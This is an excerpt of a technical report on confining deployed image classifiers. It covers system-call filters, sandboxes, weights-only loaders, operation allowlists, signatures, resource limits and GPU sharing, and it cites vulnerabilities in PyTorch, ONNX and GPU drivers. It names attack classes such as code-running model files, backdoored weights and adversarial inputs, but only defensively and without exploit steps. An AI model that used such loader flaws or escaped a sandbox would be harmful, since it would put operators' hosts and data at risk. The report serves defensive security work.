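| Weights only | Higher power use and, on some hardware, slower runs; memory errors only through a faulty kernel | A trusted graph without operations that turn values into positions or sizes | Backdoors and undiscovered kernel bugs |
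| Graph and file | Anything the process has permission to do, if the format allows code or file operations | A weights-only format or a list of permitted operations, plus a sandbox without network access | Flaws in the loader or sandbox, and wrong labels |
| Another process on the same GPU | Leftover data leaks, the model slows down, or bits flip in memory | A separate GPU for each customer, or a partition with error correction | Timing and power signals between partitions |
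| The calling program | Anything that program has permission to do, whatever the model returns | Few permissions and careful review of the program | Harmful actions within those permissions |

One person can fit the description in several rows. For example, a customer who uploads a model to a shared service and then sends it pictures controls the inputs, the weights and the graph.

### Limiting the process

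A program can't open a file, contact another computer or start a second program without a system call. A system-call filter is a list of rules that the operating system applies to each call. Each rule can allow the call, block it or stop the process.

An image classifier running on an ordinary processor needs few system calls once it has loaded. It uses them to receive pictures, return scores, manage memory and coordinate its threads. The operator can therefore load the model, then turn on a filter that blocks attempts to open files, start programs or make new connections. With the filter on, JFrog's example graph, which adds 2 to its input and overwrites the list of permitted logins, could still do the addition but could not open the list.

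Loading the model needs separate limits, because a pickle file can run code before the stricter filter starts. Linux filters cannot read the file name in a request to open a file, so operators give the process its own view of the disk, containing only the runtime and the model, both read-only. An older version of TensorFlow's security policy names nsjail, a tool that combines limits of this kind.

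Using a GPU weakens the filter. The process has to send commands to the GPU's driver, so the filter must allow them, and part of the driver runs with the operating system's privileges. GPUBreach took control of its host through such a driver.

Cutting off network access stops a malicious model from sending a stolen file directly to its maker. The classifier can still receive pictures from the calling program through a local channel. If the service needs some outside connections, the operator can set a firewall to block all except those on an approved list. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends such lists.

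Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. For example, an operator can run the image decoder, the model and the calling program as three processes under separate accounts, and let only the calling program open the customer database. An attacker who exploits the decoder then doesn't automatically gain access to the database.

The strength of a sandbox depends on how it separates programs. A container gives a process its own view of files and the network but shares the host's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own. PyTorch's developers give both as examples of sandboxes, but in their guidance for TorchServe, a program for serving models, they warn that a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted model archive. A virtual machine is safer for running untrusted code.

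These measures directly enforce one part of the confinement claim, that values cannot choose harmful system calls. They also limit the damage when a premise about the file, the graph or the kernels is false, though they don't make those premises true. They do little about heat, power or timing.

### Restricting the file, the graph and the settings

A weights-only format prevents a model's maker from running code when the model is loaded, as long as the loader works correctly. PyTorch's restricted loader has not always worked correctly. GitHub's *PyTorch* advisory of April 2025 describes a way to run code despite the restriction, and GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a memory error in the same loader. PyTorch's developers fixed both, but the second flaw appeared after the first fix, so a sandbox is still useful.

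An allowlist of operations enforces the premise that the graph holds only arithmetic. Before the model is loaded, a short program reads the name of the operation in every node, including those inside conditionals and loops, and rejects the model if any name is not on the list. A typical ResNet needs only nine operations: convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, two kinds of pooling, addition, flattening, a final matrix multiplication and softmax. None of these opens a file or uses a value as a position in an array, so the list also supports the premise about addresses. A text classifier needs a longer list because it has to look up words in a table.

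The program should also check settings and array shapes, since a stride of 200 made one PyTorch kernel write outside its array. The operator has to remember to run the check. ONNX (2026) explains in its *Security Assurance Case* that loading a file does not start ONNX's checker. A file can pass that checker and still contain nodes that break the specification.

An ONNX file can keep its weights in separate files and list the paths to them. A malicious path could lead outside the model's folder to private data, so ONNX checks these paths. ONNX Runtime lacked this check for sparse tensors until *Validate sparse tensor external file paths* added it.

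Runtime settings need an allowlist too. One Python interface to ONNX Runtime accepted any setting the caller named, including the path where the runtime saves its optimised graph, so someone who could choose the settings could overwrite a file without changing the model. ONNX Runtime's security patch limited the interface to a list of permitted settings.

### Signatures and provenance

A digital signature lets a user check that a file is the one its publisher signed. The publisher signs the file's hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever the file does. The user computes the hash of the downloaded file and checks it against the signature. Provenance records describe the model's history, such as who trained it and on what data.

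A publisher can sign a malicious model as easily as a harmless one. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which the cybersecurity agencies of New Zealand and seven other countries issued in March 2026, notes that hashes and signatures do not show whether a model was changed before publication.

The hash the user checks against must also come from somewhere the attacker cannot change. ONNX's download function compared each model's hash with one stored in the same repository as the model. An attacker who controlled the repository could supply both the model and a matching hash, according to GitHub's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026). The `silent=True` option also turned off the warning about unverified repositories. NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026) lists all ONNX versions up to 1.20.1 as affected.

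NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of the exact model versions an organisation has tested and approved. If someone has already checked the file and the graph, a signature ensures that the server loads the version they checked, but it enforces none of the five premises by itself.

### Limits on time, memory and answers

A small image file can declare a size of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels, which would take up 7.5 GB once decoded at three bytes per pixel. An operator can check the declared size before decoding, cap the process's memory and stop any request that takes too long. These limits can be tight for a classifier with fixed array shapes, because every forward pass needs the same memory and takes about the same time. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* also warns about large or malformed inputs to the company's software for optimising models.

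Such limits bound the physical effects of a forward pass, but those effects can still depend on the values. If a normal request takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 100, another program may still be able to measure a one-millisecond difference between requests.

Rate limits mainly slow an attacker down. NIST reports that recent methods for fooling a classifier without knowing its weights typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At ten queries a minute, 1,000 queries take 100 minutes, and an attacker with several accounts would need less time.

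A fixed output schema defines what the calling program accepts from the model, such as a whole number from 0 to 999. The program rejects anything else, including NaN, and looks up the number in a table that the operator wrote. The NSA recommends returning as little data as the task allows, to make it harder to reconstruct training data from a model's outputs. The schema limits what outputs can do, but it enforces none of the premises, because the confinement claim permits outputs.

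### Sharing a GPU

The simplest way to separate customers is to give each one a whole GPU. A cheaper way, which some data-centre GPUs support, is to divide a GPU into parts with their own processing units and memory. The parts still share the card's power limit, so one customer's work may affect another's speed. If customers take turns on an undivided GPU, the operator has to make sure the driver clears its memory between turns.

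Error-correcting memory makes the premise about physical effects more likely to hold, so operators should turn it on. They should not rely on it to isolate customers who may attack each other, because GPUThor succeeded despite it.

Neither measure keeps different customers' pictures separate when they share a batch. Either the graph and its kernels must keep the batch's rows apart, or the server must process each customer's pictures separately.

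### One classifier in three places

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier that uses only the nine operations listed above to sort chest X-rays. It runs the classifier on a machine that only its radiologists use. It also publishes the model on a public hub, where a clinic downloads it. A company installs the model on a shared GPU and lets anyone upload an X-ray. The hospital, the clinic and the company all run the same weights.

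| | Hospital | Clinic | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might attack | Few people, apart from an intruder or a supplier of training data | Whoever made or replaced the file | Anyone who uploads a picture, and other programs on the GPU |
| Premises most in doubt | Correct kernels, because of accidental bugs | The file and the graph | Correct kernels and physical effects |
| Protections to add first | Security updates, an account with few permissions, a fixed output schema | A weights-only format, trusted code for the architecture, a signature check, a sandbox without network access | A sandboxed decoder, limits on requests, separate rows in each batch, a separate GPU or partition |
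| Main remaining risk | Honest mistakes in the labels | A backdoor in the weights | Pictures designed to fool the classifier |

The hospital needs the least protection because it knows how it made the model. If it had started from weights on a public hub, or trained on pictures from an unknown source, PyTorch's developers would consider its model untrusted too. The hospital would then face the clinic's main remaining risk, a backdoor, even on a private machine.

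The clinic can't tell from the file alone that the model is harmless. The NSA recommends inspecting downloaded models in a separate, secure area before using them. A valid signature would let the clinic rule out that someone else had replaced the model, so it would only have to decide whether it trusts the hospital.

PyTorch's developers also warn against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even in a sandbox. This is sensible if the model contains code. If the clinic loads only weights into a trusted graph, the X-ray can affect only the label, which goes back to the clinic, and physical signals such as timing. The warning then seems stricter than necessary, unless an attacker can run another program on the same machine.

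The company may need the most protection even if it trusts the hospital completely, because it faces dangers that don't come from the weights. Its decoder processes strangers' files, different strangers' pictures may share a batch, and other workloads on the same GPU may be able to measure or disturb the model.

### Why the labels can still be wrong

A classifier can give wrong labels even if every protection works. In the two-label example from the beginning, changing the bias for B changed the answer but not the operations. Both versions would make the same system calls and return one valid label. If the maker signs the altered version, it also passes the signature check. The five premises restrict how a model can affect its host, but the confinement claim still allows it to do so through the label it returns, even when that label is false.

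Other methods protect the labels that the classifier outputs. NIST names three that have held up against inputs designed to fool a classifier: smoothing, formal verification and adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Smoothing and adversarial training usually make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. According to NIST, how to design models that are both accurate and resistant to such inputs is an open problem. NIST cites one group of researchers who defeated 13 published defences.

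NIST also recommends treating models as untrusted parts of a system and designing applications to limit the harm from bad outputs. In the hospital, for example, the classifier could set the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays but could not exclude any from being read.

### Who is responsible for isolation?

Government agencies and software developers mostly make the organisation that deploys the model responsible for isolating it. NSA wrote its guidance for organisations that run models developed elsewhere, but it also tells them to require a threat model from the main developer. NCSC-NZ recommends defining shared responsibilities in contracts, because unclear responsibilities can leave gaps in security.

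NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks and defences but is not a checklist for operators. NIST (2026) began a more practical document in January with an outline of security controls for predictive systems. The proposed controls include process isolation, output filtering, provenance and automatic voltage controls. NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. In October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline for predictive systems.

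Runtime developers put more of the burden on the operator. PyTorch's policy advises users to "prefer" a sandbox for untrusted models, while the policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells them to "always" use one. The llama.cpp policy also makes the operator responsible for keeping models that share memory from accessing each other's data. If an operator has to expose llama.cpp to an untrusted network, its developers advise against using its own server program. Neither project counts the dangers listed in its advice on secure use as vulnerabilities in its software.

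TensorFlow's developers do not consider one model exhausting a server's resources a vulnerability, because operators can limit requests and restart failed servers. They refer reports of attacks on GPUs to the manufacturer. Under Apache's guidance for Spark, a data-processing system, the user or deploying organisation has final responsibility for loading models.

This division makes sense because a runtime's developers don't know which files a hospital wants to protect or who shares its machines, so only the operator can set those permissions. But an operator is poorly placed to find a memory error in a loader. Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and model-sharing sites only partly address the risks of loading models, often by shifting responsibility to users.

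ONNX's developers divide responsibility more clearly. They aim to make reading an untrusted file memory-safe and take responsibility for memory errors there, but they leave users to guard against excessive resource use. They don't yet consider ONNX's reference implementation, which can execute models, safe for untrusted inputs in production. ONNX (2026), an earlier draft of the same document, excludes ONNX Runtime and other inference engines from its scope because they are separate projects. The developers' memory-safety aim therefore covers reading the clinic's file but not running the forward pass.
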